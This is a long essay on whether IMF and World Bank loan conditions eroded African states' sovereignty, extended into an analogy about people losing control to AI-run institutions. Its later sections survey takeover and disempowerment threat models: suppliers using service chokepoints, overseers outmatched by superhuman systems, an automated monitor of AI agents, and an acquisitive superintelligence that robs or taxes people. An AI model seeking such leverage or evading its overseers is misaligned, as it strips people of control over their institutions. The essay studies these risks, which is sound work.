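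Easterly has since softened his view. His 2019 paper *In Search of Reforms for Growth* quotes his old verdict that repeated adjustment lending had no positive effect on policies or growth, then examines newer data. Extreme inflation, black markets in currency and similar distortions had become much rarer since the 1990s, and the countries that improved most also tended to grow faster. Africa grew well after reform, following two lost decades. Easterly does not claim that the reforms caused the growth. The new data weaken the case that the policies had failed, but they do not show that the lending worked, because he had found that policies improved just as much in countries that borrowed little.

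### Health and poverty

The best comparative evidence on health comes from a 2020 study by Timon Forster and three of the researchers who studied bureaucracies. They analyzed up to 137 developing countries between 1980 and 2014 and found that structural adjustment reduced access to health care and increased deaths among newborns. They traced the harm mainly to conditions on jobs and wages.

Spending cuts seem to explain only part of this. A 2017 study of 16 West African countries by some of the same researchers estimated that each extra binding condition reduced government health spending per person by about 0.25 per cent, so ten more would reduce it by only about 2.5 per cent. Losing nurses could do more harm. Reinsberg and colleagues cite research on the West African Ebola outbreak, which found that pay reforms under Fund programmes had led qualified health workers to emigrate and that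 decentralising health care had made it harder to organise a response.

Much of this work comes from one group of researchers who use similar methods and the same database of conditions, so a mistake in either could affect all of it. Still, the studies agree with one another, and one would expect a shortage of nurses after cuts to their pay.

In a separate study, Easterly found that adjustment lending weakened the link between growth and poverty, so the poor gained less when the economy grew and lost less when it shrank. He suggests this may be because lenders demanded less austerity during recessions than during recoveries.

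### Good policy and local control

Who chose a policy is a separate question from whether it was good. Ghana's devaluation probably left most cocoa farmers better off, but the government accepted it when it was out of money and had already asked Moscow for help without success. Tanzania's refusal to devalue from 1979 was its government's own decision, and shops ran out of goods.

Przeworski and Vreeland found that some governments entered Fund programmes both for the money and to shield themselves from the political cost of reforms. A finance minister who favours spending cuts can sign an agreement and tell parliament that the Fund requires them. The minister then gets the policy he prefers, while voters and the rest of the cabinet lose control over it.

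The two best-known recoveries, in Ghana and Uganda, began under leaders who had not been elected. Rawlings had taken power in a coup and did not face an election until 1992. Museveni had won a civil war, and Ugandans first voted for a president under his rule in 1996, with parties still barred from competing. The recoveries are evidence that adjustment could work, but they provide little evidence of whether an elected government could have carried it out, or dropped it if it had gone wrong.

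Governments often found it harder to drop a policy than to adopt it, even when they had never wanted it. Mozambique took about six years to begin undoing the cashew reform.

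## Whether a state that accepts conditions has lost sovereignty

Whether Mozambique lost any sovereignty by accepting the cashew reform depends partly on how free its ministers were to refuse and partly on what "sovereignty" means. Douglas Zormelo and David Williams started from much the same facts about aid and conditions but reached nearly opposite answers.

### The legal argument

Zormelo asked only whether conditions broke the rules of international relations as they stood in 1996, and left aside whether those rules were fair. No state is free of all rules, he points out, since trade agreements limit what governments may do. He therefore counts a state as sovereign if it is subject to no rules except those of international law, including the agreements it has joined. An international organisation infringes a member's sovereignty only when it goes beyond the powers its members gave it.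 For the Fund, his argument has four premises:

- States joined voluntarily and knew what membership involved.
- The Fund's articles let it attach conditions to loans, explicitly so since 1969.
- The conditions stayed within those powers, because the Executive Board set them under guidelines that applied the articles.
- A government that disliked the conditions could decline the loan, and some governments did.

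He concludes that the Fund infringed nobody's legal sovereignty.

The premise that states joined voluntarily is sound for most of Africa, where governments became members within a few years of independence, long before they needed emergency loans. It is weakest for Mozambique, whose membership was hardly voluntary if, as de Renzio and Hanlon say, donors withheld food aid in 1983 to make the country join.

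The premise about powers has a different problem, which is that limits on a lender protect borrowers very little if the lender can interpret them to allow what it wants to do. When a member disputes the meaning of the Fund's articles, the Fund's own Executive Board rules on it, and the only appeal is to the Fund's governors. So the board that agreed in 1988 not to read its limits strictly was also responsible for judging whether it had exceeded them. The World Bank's mandate excludes politics, but Zormelo finds it hard to call the Bank's governance conditions an infringement because the Bank defines everything it does in economic terms.

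Under the 1979 guidelines a Fund loan was not an international agreement, so Zormelo goes too far when he also says that borrowers must comply because states have to keep their promises. The mistake does not weaken his conclusion, because if a government could drop a programme without breaking any treaty, the Fund had no legal right to its obedience.

Zormelo concedes most on whether governments were free to refuse loans. Poor countries often had no other source of money, and where one existed, it usually depended on the Fund's and the Bank's "seal of approval". They did not negotiate as equals, and desperation usually made them willing to adopt what the lenders recommended. Powerful members also influenced who got loans. Zormelo cites a World Bank loan to Argentina in 1988 that resulted from American pressure, and the easier terms on which Britain had borrowed from the Fund in 1967. He says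 that rich countries would not have accepted such leverage over themselves. He still calls acceptance voluntary, because governments had often rejected loans or failed to keep to the terms. But refusals such as Tanzania's and Zambia's don't show that a government could afford to go without the money.

Zormelo admits that conditions about elections and human rights appear to contradict a 1970 United Nations declaration, which gives every people the right to determine its political status without outside interference. He again replies that governments may decline the money, but he adds that governments are not themselves sovereign, because they hold their authority from the citizens. In his view, outsiders may therefore put pressure on a tyrannical government if its own people are demanding change.

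That argument could justify interference, but it does not show that none took place. It is also stronger for political conditions than for economic ones. Kenyans and Malawians campaigned for multi-party elections in the early 1990s, but Zambians rioted against higher maize meal prices.

### Williams on sovereignty and its rivals

Williams thinks a fixed definition of sovereignty has little use, because the idea has always competed with others. Even the Peace of Westphalia of 1648, which many scholars treat as the start of the modern state system, limited what rulers could do about religion and tolls. After the French Revolution, people increasingly expected a state to put universal ideals into practice, which gave outsiders a reason to impose them. Nineteenth-century colonial powers justified their rule by a "standard of civilisation" that included free trade and reasonably efficient administration.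 Williams argues that since about 1980 lenders' commitment to development and good government has increasingly "trumped" their respect for sovereignty in the same way.

He anticipates the reply that governments had signed contracts freely, and says it shows "a certain naivety" about the two sides' relations. He does not explain why, but the reason is clear from his evidence on aid dependence. A government that could not pay its own running costs was bargaining with institutions whose approval most other donors required. He also thinks the reply misses a larger change, in which international organisations gained authority over matters that states had once settled at home. Both sides kept up appearances, with ministers signing letters agreeing to projects and the Bank describing its decisions as the outcome of discussion. He doubts that the sovereignty of the poorest countries amounted to much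 more than "a show".

Williams is right that consent on paper shows little about control, but "a show" is too strong. He acknowledges that governments bargained, dissembled and dragged their feet, which they could do because no lender had the authority to replace them. He may also overstate the role of ideals. Donors excused Uganda's ban on party competition while punishing Kenya, and allies of powerful countries regained access to loans sooner. This suggests that respect for sovereignty gave way to lenders' interests as well as to their principles. Williams's later paper, *Ownership, sovereignty and global governance* (2006), puts more weight on power and calls international politics "profoundly hierarchical" for the vast majority of states.

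### Recognition, autonomy and coercion

*Sovereignty* (1999), by the American political scientist Stephen Krasner, offers a way to separate the two positions. Krasner argues that rulers have usually respected one another's legal recognition but have treated a country's right to exclude outside authority as much more provisional. He calls this "organized hypocrisy" because the principle survives even though states often violate it.

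Krasner (2001), in *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, calls recognition "international legal sovereignty" and freedom from outside authority "Vattelian sovereignty". A state has the legal right to make agreements, and it can use that right to sign away part of its Vattelian sovereignty. In his view, conditional loans can do this and still be consistent with international legal sovereignty. Zormelo can therefore be right about recognition while Williams is right about outside authority.

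Krasner also shows that the practice is old. In 1881 the Ottoman Empire, close to default, let its creditors take over some of its revenues, including those from its salt and tobacco monopolies, and by 1912 the creditors' own tax administration had more than 8,000 employees. After Greece's finances collapsed in 1897, a commission with one member from each major power took control of enough Greek revenue to cover the foreign debt and a war indemnity. The Fund, by contrast, never collected a borrower's taxes. Outside control may have grown after 1980, as Williams argues, but from an unusually low level.

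Lenders have reason to want such control, because they cannot sue a government as they would a private borrower and can rarely seize collateral. Renaissance bankers dealt with this risk by charging kings high interest, and the kings often defaulted. Later borrowers got cheaper loans by accepting conditions that gave lenders some say over their policies.

Krasner treats loans with conditions as contracts, not coercion. A state offered a contract can refuse and stay as it was, so it signs only if it expects to gain. In coercion, the stronger side removes that option, and the weaker side ends up worse off whether it gives in or not.

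A country whose coffee income has collapsed cannot stay as it was, but a Fund loan is still a contract if the Fund did not cause the collapse and only offers new money. Tanzania's settlement of 1986 is harder to classify, because its donors had cut existing aid to push it into an agreement. If that aid was part of the status quo, the donors took the status quo away and coerced Tanzania, but if aid is a gift that the giver may end at any time, they only stopped giving. The instalment that the Bank blocked during Mozambique's cashew dispute raises the same question. Krasner's distinction cannot settle such cases until somebody decides what the borrower was entitled to expect.

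### Consent when every alternative is unacceptable

Philosophers disagree about whether need alone can make a choice involuntary. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), held that it cannot. In his view, a choice is still voluntary when nature, or other people acting within their rights, narrowed the options. Lenders had a right to keep their money, so on this view a government that signed because it had no better option signed voluntarily. Zormelo has to assume something like this view to get from "no alternatives" to "voluntary".

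Serena Olsaretti, in *Liberty, Desert and the Market* (2004), argues against Nozick that a choice is not voluntary if a person makes it because she has no acceptable alternative, whoever or whatever caused this. She imagines a woman living in a city surrounded by desert. The woman is free to leave but stays because she would die on the way, so her choice is not voluntary. Another woman lives in a city enclosed by an electric fence. She is not free to leave, but her choice to stay is voluntary because she likes the city and would stay anyway.

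Olsaretti's account distinguishes between governments that signed similar agreements. By the 1990s Uganda's finance ministry wanted low inflation for its own reasons, so it accepted that policy voluntarily even if it had no acceptable alternative. Mozambique's ministers gave up the cashew policy because they feared losing nearly all their aid, so their choice was not voluntary. The account is harder to apply to countries than to people, because the minister who signs is rarely the person who would go without medicine if he refused, and an alternative he finds acceptable might be disastrous for a hospital patient.

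Even an involuntary agreement can be fair and binding. A patient who agrees to surgery because she would otherwise die has no acceptable alternative, but nobody thinks the surgeon has wronged her. The terms also matter. In an English case of 1903, the master of a tug demanded "£1,000 or no rope" from the master of a ship in danger, who agreed. The court set the bargain aside and awarded £200, even though the tug had not caused the danger. By analogy, a condition that helped a country recover and repay would be easier to defend than one that served a donor's exporters, even if the government was equally desperate in both cases.

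International law gives states much less protection against economic and political pressure than against force. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty is void if a state obtained it by the unlawful threat or use of force. A group of mostly developing countries wanted "force" to include economic and political pressure. Western governments objected, and the conference settled for a separate declaration condemning such pressure. Some weaker states had therefore tried and failed to change the distinction that Zormelo's argument relies on.

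### Power that a lender does not use

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination. One party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices at will, whether or not it does. His standard example is a slave with a kindly master. The master may never give an order, but the slave still depends on his goodwill. In *The Globalized Republican Ideal* (2016), Pettit applies this to whole peoples and says that no other state, international agency or multinational company should dominate them. According to *The Domination of States* (2016), he reasons that anyone who dominates a state also dominates its citizens.

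Even while Nordic donors were funding Tanzania and asking for little in return, the country controlled its own policy only for as long as they chose to keep paying. Looking at the conditions attached to aid would not reveal this weakness.

Pettit's idea also gives a reason to prefer strict conditions to vague ones, because a government that knows its credit ceiling and the consequences of exceeding it can plan. One that has signed an impossible list depends on its lenders' goodwill, like the slave with the kindly master, even if it gets every waiver it asks for.

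Pettit was not very worried about international agencies. In a passage that E-International Relations quotes, he writes that states "can control international agencies quite effectively". That is true of the United States, which has a veto at the Fund, but much less true of the poor members, which had few votes. Richer states often used their economic power over these members through the Fund, which Pettit does regard as a danger.

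Pettit's account is hard to apply to lending, because refusing someone a loan does not obviously interfere with them. In *Republicanism* (1997), he counts a pharmacist who will sell an urgently needed medicine only on extortionate terms as interfering, because the customer is left worse off than by the usual standard. Aid has no agreed standard, so the question about Tanzania's donors arises again. A people's own ruler may also dominate them more than a lender does. Mobutu dominated Zaireans far more directly than the Fund did, but Erwin Blumenthal, the central banker whom the Fund nominated, was still not answerable to them.

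### What legal sovereignty still gave

Governments would not have defended legal sovereignty so stubbornly if it had been worthless. It left them several powers that a colony lacked.

| Power | Example | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| To refuse | Mozambique kept its land in state hands | Zambia's break with the Fund cost it aid |
| To delay | Kenya kept its maize board for over a decade | It still needed the next loan |
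| To vote | Poor countries had a majority in the UN General Assembly | Votes in the Fund and the Bank depended mostly on money |
| To change partners | Governments could borrow from China | After a default, creditors usually wanted a Fund programme |
| To resume control | Mozambique revived its cashew factories | It took about six years, and secrecy |

The vote was worth more than it appears from the Fund's voting rules. Zormelo notes that poor countries insisted on legal equality but also obtained special treatment because they were poor. Under world trade rules and the Lomé Convention, a European agreement with former colonies, they got easier access to rich countries' markets without having to offer the same in return. Krasner (2001) adds that recognition guarantees a weak state access to international organisations and sometimes to international finance. A province in the same financial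 trouble could not have joined the Fund.

The power to resume control probably mattered most in the long run. A government that finds other money can let a loan agreement expire without asking permission. Ghana could therefore end a Fund programme on its own, whereas as the Gold Coast it had needed Britain's consent to leave the empire.

A state could have the legal right to set its own economic policy but lack the means to use it. The Broker's *Aid recipients still on a short leash*, a review of a study of eight African countries, reports that Ghana, Mali, Mozambique, Tanzania and Zambia had little control over the policies they carried out, and Rwanda only slightly more. Ethiopia and Botswana had largely kept control, although all eight had the same legal standing.

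### Disagreements about facts and about the word

Much of the dispute is about the meaning of "sovereignty". Cherkaoui (2022) defines it as a right together with, "in theory", the capacity to impose the state's authority, and finds that aid challenges it. Fraser calls Mozambique, Tanzania and Uganda some of the "least sovereign" countries in the world, meaning that they depended heavily on outsiders. Zormelo would agree that they were dependent but deny that this made them less sovereign. He asks only about legal powers and force, so no evidence about poverty, debt or the number of conditions could change his answer. He is largely right in his sense of the word, though he is too confident that lenders will keep within their own limits. If sovereignty means freedom from outside authority, Williams is closer to the truth about the poorest borrowers, at least for their budgets and exchange rates.

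Other disagreements are about facts that differ by country and year, such as whether anyone else would have lent, whether the lender made the alternatives worse before offering its terms, and whether the government could later reverse what it had agreed to.

Zormelo deliberately set aside the moral question of whether it is right for lenders to use a need they did not create to obtain changes they sincerely think are good. Christopher Kilby, in *Aid and Sovereignty* (1999), considers it from the citizens' point of view and warns that conditions meant to make aid effective may indirectly violate their right to self-determination.

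## How people could keep their rights while AI-run institutions set the terms

Governments pay attention to ordinary people partly because they need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies do so partly because they need workers and customers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could remove this need while leaving people's legal rights in place. People would then be rather like an indebted state that keeps the legal right to set its own policy but has very little bargaining power.

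### Why states and markets have served people

People influence the economy and the state deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, but they also do it without trying, by working and buying things. Shops sell coffee because many people can pay for it, and they can pay because employers need their work. In the United States, payments for labour are about 60 per cent of national output and consumer spending is about 70 per cent, so people account for most of both supply and demand. Kulveit and colleagues think that in politics, too, this unplanned influence may matter more than elections.

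Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, argue that governments extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers. Even a dictator needs people to serve as police, and they can refuse an order or stand aside during a coup. If AI systems did most of the work, generated most of the tax revenue and provided the government's security, the government would lose much less by ignoring the public. A firm that replaced its staff to keep up with its rivals would contribute to this result without intending it, even if no AI system sought power.

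As evidence, Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. The record of such states is mixed. Botswana has relied heavily on diamonds and has held regular multi-party elections since independence, and Norway remained a democracy after it found oil. But both countries still needed people as officials, workers and police, so neither shows what would happen without that need. Pensioners are another partial exception. They do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them because they vote, though the workers who pay for those pensions also expect to draw one later. Kulveit and colleagues accept that nobody has seen a society that could do without its people, which makes their central claim hard to test.

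### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for a situation in which people stay well off but lose their share of influence. Suppose people control $90 of every $100 spent in an economy. If the economy grows tenfold and they then control $120 of every $1,000, they are a third richer, but their share of spending has fallen from 90 to 12 per cent, and most producers now serve other customers. Crime and petty corruption could also fall and services improve while citizens had less and less say over public life. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are in some ways livelier than ever but have a marginal place in the states around them. Uganda in the 1990s, which had fast growth and donor-funded reforms, is a parallel from outside their argument.

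Under absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs or lose basic freedoms. AI-run firms might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, making food and housing unaffordable while entertainment stayed cheap. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction. The argument for extinction requires many more steps than the argument that people would lose influence, so the evidence for it is weaker.

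*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that people could prosper and still permanently lose control. Rising wages wouldn't prove that people had kept control either. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow for a time and then collapse before AI has taken over every task. But people who hand work to AI aren't necessarily disempowered. Sienicki and Sienicki note that they may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

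### A city council and its supplier

A city council could keep its legal right to set the budget but lose much of its practical control over it. In a hypothetical case, a city with a budget of $400 million a year hires a firm whose AI systems schedule the buses, answer residents' questions, pay benefits and draft the annual budget. People own the firm's shares, but its systems make most of its important decisions, so it counts as an AI-run institution. The arrangement saves the city $30 million a year, and the city has let 900 officials go. The council can still lawfully amend or reject any budget, but the contract allows the firm to suspend its services if the council passes one that the firm's systems have not certified as affordable.

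One year the councillors want to reopen the libraries with human staff. They estimate that this would bring residents a net benefit of $12 million a year. The system offers them three budgets, none of which includes the libraries. The council could vote for the libraries anyway, but it might lose its buses and benefit payments.

Leaving the firm would cost the city $90 million, or $18 million a year over a five-year contract, to rebuild its records, train people and run two systems side by side for eighteen months. If it went back to human staff, it would also lose the annual saving of $30 million. On cost alone, the council should accept any term that harms the city less than leaving would.

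| Millions of dollars a year | Return to human staff | Move to an equally good rival | Move to a rival with portable records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of moving | 18 | 18 | 3 |
| Savings lost | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Largest cost the council would accept to stay | 48 | 18 | 3 |

The councillors will therefore give up the libraries in the first two cases. If the city's records are in a format any supplier can use, moving costs only $15 million in total, and the councillors can insist on the libraries and leave if the supplier refuses.

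The city also has to find the money quickly. If it has $40 million in reserve and nobody will lend it another $50 million, it cannot pay for the $90 million move, even if moving would save money in the long run. Reserves made a similar difference in Botswana's and Zambia's dealings with the Fund.

### Dependence for income and services

The city's residents depend on the supplier for services, and if AI had also taken most of their jobs, they might depend on the state for income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that paying people out of AI profits would give the state economic leverage over its citizens just as it stopped needing their taxes. Aid gave donors similar leverage over governments such as Malawi's.

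A citizen's position is in some ways better than an aid-dependent state's. A benefit is usually a legal entitlement that a court can enforce, whereas no court could make Sweden continue its aid to Tanzania. People also own today's AI firms, directly or through pension funds, and parliaments can tax and regulate them. Tanzania could not tax the IMF or pass a law that bound it. A national parliament could help the invented city a good deal by requiring suppliers to keep records portable and to give two years' notice before withdrawing a service.

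But this advantage is unevenly spread. In a country with no large AI firm, few citizens own shares in one, and the government can regulate a foreign supplier only to the extent that the supplier wants to keep selling there. Ownership can also become a formality, since shareholders may know too little to overrule the systems that run their company. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI firms to use their growing wealth to influence the laws that govern them, as tobacco companies did for decades.

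### Another supplier

Rival firms may be eager for the city's business, but it cannot easily move to one of them. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) describes whole states in this position. A government can have legal jurisdiction over a service and still be unable to change provider without disrupting it. To switch, it would have to rewrite its applications for another company's interface, transfer large datasets, replace the systems that check people's identities and retrain its staff. Regulators may also have strong legal powers but too few qualified people to use them.

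Tran uses the term "retained option value" for the practical alternatives a government still has after committing to a technology. On the invented figures, portable records would cut the city's cost of moving to a rival by $15 million a year, and would limit what the current supplier could demand even if the city stayed. The mechanism is plausible, but nobody seems to know how many states are stuck with a supplier in this way. Tran examined indicators from the OECD, the IMF and the World Bank and found that they mostly don't measure the ability to change provider.

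Supply is also concentrated. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run the most advanced systems. The paper compares access to AI with satellite navigation. The United States could deny other countries its GPS signal in a crisis, and this possibility alone led Europe and China to build their own systems and Russia to revive an old one, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Small countries could not have done this, just as the Fund's poorest members could not have founded a rival to it.

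Open-weight models offer a cheaper way out of dependence. Their developers publish the numerical values that make the models work, so anyone with enough computers can run a copy that the developer cannot take back. The copy may be less capable than the leading models. In July 2026 the Chinese firm Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. British and American government testers had it attempt a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network. It reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. The test measured hacking, so it is weak evidence of how well Kimi K3 would run a bus service. Still, even an older or weaker model would give a city a fallback, which Tanzania lacked in 1985. Woodward and Rogoyski add that China could restrict its firms' future models.

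Some debtor states had outside patrons, as Tanzania had the Nordic countries and Mobutu's Zaire had the West. A city can appeal to its national government, and a country can turn to a rival power. Humanity as a whole would have no outside patron, so if AI-run institutions everywhere offered much the same terms, people could not get better ones elsewhere. But the institutions might instead compete for customers, as the superpowers once competed for allies.

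### Terms of access and their enforcement

The city's contract works much like a performance criterion in a Fund loan, because the supplier can stop the service when the council breaks a term. Woodward and Rogoyski call this kind of power a chokepoint, an idea they take from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who applied it to financial messaging and the internet. The Fund's gatekeeping is a chokepoint too. In each case, one institution can cut a user off from something it can't easily get elsewhere.

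The IMF answered to governments, so its borrowers had people to lobby. Nyerere asked Margaret Thatcher for help, and Joseph Stiglitz took Ethiopia's side from inside the World Bank. AI firms today also have human executives, and the firms' home governments can overrule them. An institution run almost entirely by AI might have no sympathetic official to persuade. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI officials to appeal to governments that value control, because such officials, if controllable, would not build up power of their own or refuse orders out of personal conviction.

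Enforcement could differ even more. Lenders relied on the borrower's own officials to carry out reforms, which let Moi keep Kenya's maize board for years. The city's supplier already runs the buses and pays the benefits, so it does not need the council's staff to carry out its terms.

The supplier would also notice evasion sooner. Fund economists looked at a country's accounts every few months. An automated monitor at the AI company Anthropic checks every action by its AI research and engineering agents before it takes effect, usually within seconds, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* In August 2026 the company analysed more than a billion of the agents' decisions, and the monitor blocked about one in 47,000. Anthropic was checking AI agents on its own platform, which is much easier than watching people, but a city whose payments, contracts and staffing all pass through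 one system would be almost as easy to watch. Mozambique's officials revived the cashew factories quietly over five years, whereas the invented council would struggle to make even one hire without the supplier's systems recording it.

### Advice that officials ratify

Kulveit and colleagues think politicians may come to rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is, though the politicians would still legally make the decisions. Ministers in aid-dependent states were in this position when they signed plans that donors had drafted, and they kept their formal authority but lost real authority. How much worse the politicians' position would be depends on how much more the AI system knows than anyone who might check it.

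*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) uses central banks to explain why the size of the gap in ability between an institution and its overseers matters. Most members of a parliament know less about interest rates than the central bank's governor. But with help from staff economists, they can check whether inflation is on target, question the governor in public and appoint a replacement. If secrecy weakens one of these checks, the other two still work. Rost argues that all three would fail together with a system far more capable than any human institution, because each depends on people being able to judge the system's performance for themselves. The system would also understand its overseers much better than they understood it.

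Suppose the city's auditor, a council committee and the local newspaper each independently catch 70 per cent of bad budget decisions. Only 2.7 per cent of bad decisions will get past all three. But if all three have to ask the supplier's system to explain the figures, so that whatever misleads one misleads the others, up to 30 per cent will get through, even though the city has as many checks as before.

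Officials can use advice without giving up control if they can disagree with it. In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes, but only with warnings about its limits and only to inform the sentence. Rost thinks this arrangement lasted because judges could still form their own view. The company claimed the program's workings as a trade secret. A law could in principle have forced it to disclose them, but disclosure would not help if a program's reasoning were beyond human understanding.

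Rost's case against oversight assumes a system more capable than any human institution across a broad range of government work. No such system runs any public body today, and the gap between the Fund and its borrowers was never that wide. Meles Zenawi could argue economics with visiting officials, and a weaker ministry could at least hire an economist who understood the Fund's models. Rost also considers only one system. A council that could get a second opinion from a rival supplier's AI might keep more control, as long as the two systems did not make the same mistakes.

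### Votes on a short list

The councillors vote freely among three budgets, but the decision about the libraries was made earlier, when the AI system drew up the list. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, imagines whole democracies working this way. Elections continue and representatives approve what AI systems recommend, while power moves to those systems. This closely resembles Mkandawire's "choiceless democracies", although he was writing about lenders and investors.

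Sahoo adds that institutions come to treat human deliberation as slow and expensive, and that each time they skip it, people lose some of the skill they would need to take decisions back. In Sahoo's simulations, people's capacity to govern falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with the usual safeguards. These figures come from equations Sahoo chose, not from data on real institutions, so they are not a forecast. There is better evidence that structural adjustment weakened civil services, probably in part by driving out able officials. The invented city has lost 900 officials, presumably including some who could draft a budget.

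Voters can elect a national government that will regulate the supplier or break it up, an option Zambians did not have. People can also protest, as Kenyans did against the tax bill of 2024. Kulveit and colleagues fear that a state with advanced AI could predict and shut down such protests before they had any effect. If they are right, people would lose a means of resistance that citizens kept in even the most dependent African states.

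The council has not lost control for good by Sienicki and Sienicki's standard. It still has its legal powers, it could save up the money to move, and parliament could change the law on contracts. It is in more danger if it spends the annual saving and nobody in the city remembers how to run the services.

### AI-run work and dependence on suppliers in 2026

Anthropic has published one of the few measurements of how much of an organisation's work AI directs. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude models "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used a scale developed by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" is one step below full autonomy and means that the AI can complete most of a task from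 a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area Anthropic measured.

The company produced the figure from its own internal records, such as messages between staff. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries its own risk. The figure rose so much within six months that moderate errors would not change the direction, but the exact percentage deserves little weight.

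"Under human supervision" can also cover a lot of delegation. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Mint reports that, after the agents have acted, a separate system flags roughly 100,000 records of their work a week for more automated checks, and about 50 of these reach a human reviewer. Staff also supervise the agents during their own work, so people see far more than those 50 cases, but AI does most of the checking at this scale. On this evidence, Anthropic is not an AI-run institution, since people supervise even the work that Claude leads, and the figures cover research and development, not how the company is run.

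A US government order tested dependence on access to AI models in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June the government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it disabled both models for everybody. The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic, which had an interest in the matter, said that weaker models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

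Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a government can withdraw an advanced model at any time without notice, and that customers' contracts usually give them no remedy. The episode supports them, but it is much weaker evidence that users had come to depend on these models, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days and customers could fall back on Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* pointed out the danger of setting software to adopt the newest model automatically, and the firms that had done so were most at risk. A city that had run its benefits on one model for five years would have suffered far more from the nineteen-day suspension than a firm that had switched to the model only days before.

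The suspension also showed that people could still command an AI company. Officials in Washington gave the order, and Anthropic obeyed it the same day. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to partners it had vetted, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. But foreign users could not vote for the government that cut them off, much as Malawians could not vote for the governments that later cut their aid. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody else might switch off overnight, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

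## Whether AI-run institutions would have reason to leave people real choices

Lenders left debtor governments some choice over policy partly because they wanted repayment, allies, friendly votes at the United Nations and success stories such as Uganda. Each of these gave borrowers something to bargain with.

People still matter to AI firms as customers, workers and voters. If AI took over most human work, people would have little to offer except what they owned, such as land, and whatever they could still produce. A selfish AI-run institution would then leave people choices only if it gained more from their willing cooperation than from overriding them.

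### An acquisitive superintelligence

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) asks when this would be true of an AI far more capable than any person. The AI in his example gives no weight to human welfare. Its goal is to make paperclips, which requires zinc that people own, and it can either buy the zinc or steal it.

In Thompson's starting case, governments can still punish the AI, for example by fining it or limiting its electricity. They will do so if they would lose less from punishing it than from the theft. The AI expects this, so it pays the market price instead of stealing. Thompson then removes people's protections from the example.

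Suppose the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals nearby. If it takes all the zinc people produce, they will move some of their production to a rival that takes less. The AI may therefore "skim", taking part of the zinc and leaving enough that people stay. Thompson calls this a "market for theft".

Even if people have nowhere to go, because one AI dominates or rival AIs collude, an AI that expects to stay in charge may tax them instead of robbing them. People who lose everything have little reason to produce much the next year. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a lasting stake in his subjects' output will limit what he takes.

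The same calculation applies to skimming and taxing. Let S be what the AI gets in the first year by taking everything, s what it gets in each later year after doing so, and T what it gets every year by holding back. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much it values next year's income compared with this year's. Holding back pays if

T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s)

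If S is 100, T is 30 and s is 10, the AI holds back when δ is at least 70/90, or about 0.78. Thompson expects a digital mind with no natural lifespan to be at least this patient. But a ruler who fears being overthrown has little reason to protect next year's harvest, however long he might live. Strong rivals could therefore make an AI less patient, though they also give people somewhere to flee.

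In Thompson's last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. It would steal any surplus, so people produce only enough to live on. The AI can then ignore them or pay in advance for zinc they will make later, and it pays if the later zinc is worth the wait. Thompson adapted this case from a study of how people in west central Africa traded with bandits before colonial rule.

Thompson says human welfare worsens from each case to the next, and for most of them the reason is clear. People who can punish theft get the full price. People who can only flee lose some of their zinc, but the threat of flight limits the loss. People who cannot flee depend entirely on the AI's patience, and an impatient AI takes whatever they have every year. The credit case does not fit this pattern, because when the AI pays in advance, people get the same payoff as in ordinary trade, the highest in the model.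 They end up at subsistence only if the AI is too impatient to pay.

The threat to stop producing also assumes that the AI cannot force people to work. Thompson briefly discusses slavery and argues that a patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education if these raised output. That may be true, but it protects people only as a source of zinc. In the model, people under the monopolist make no decisions, whereas even the weakest debtor government could delay.

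### If human output becomes worthless

Thompson assumes that T is larger than s, so the AI gets more each year by taxing productive people than it would after robbing them. The invented figures below show what happens as human output loses value. In the last column, the AI can make better use of the land and power stations than people can.

| | Productive people | Less valuable output | Land worth more without people |
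|---|---|---|---|
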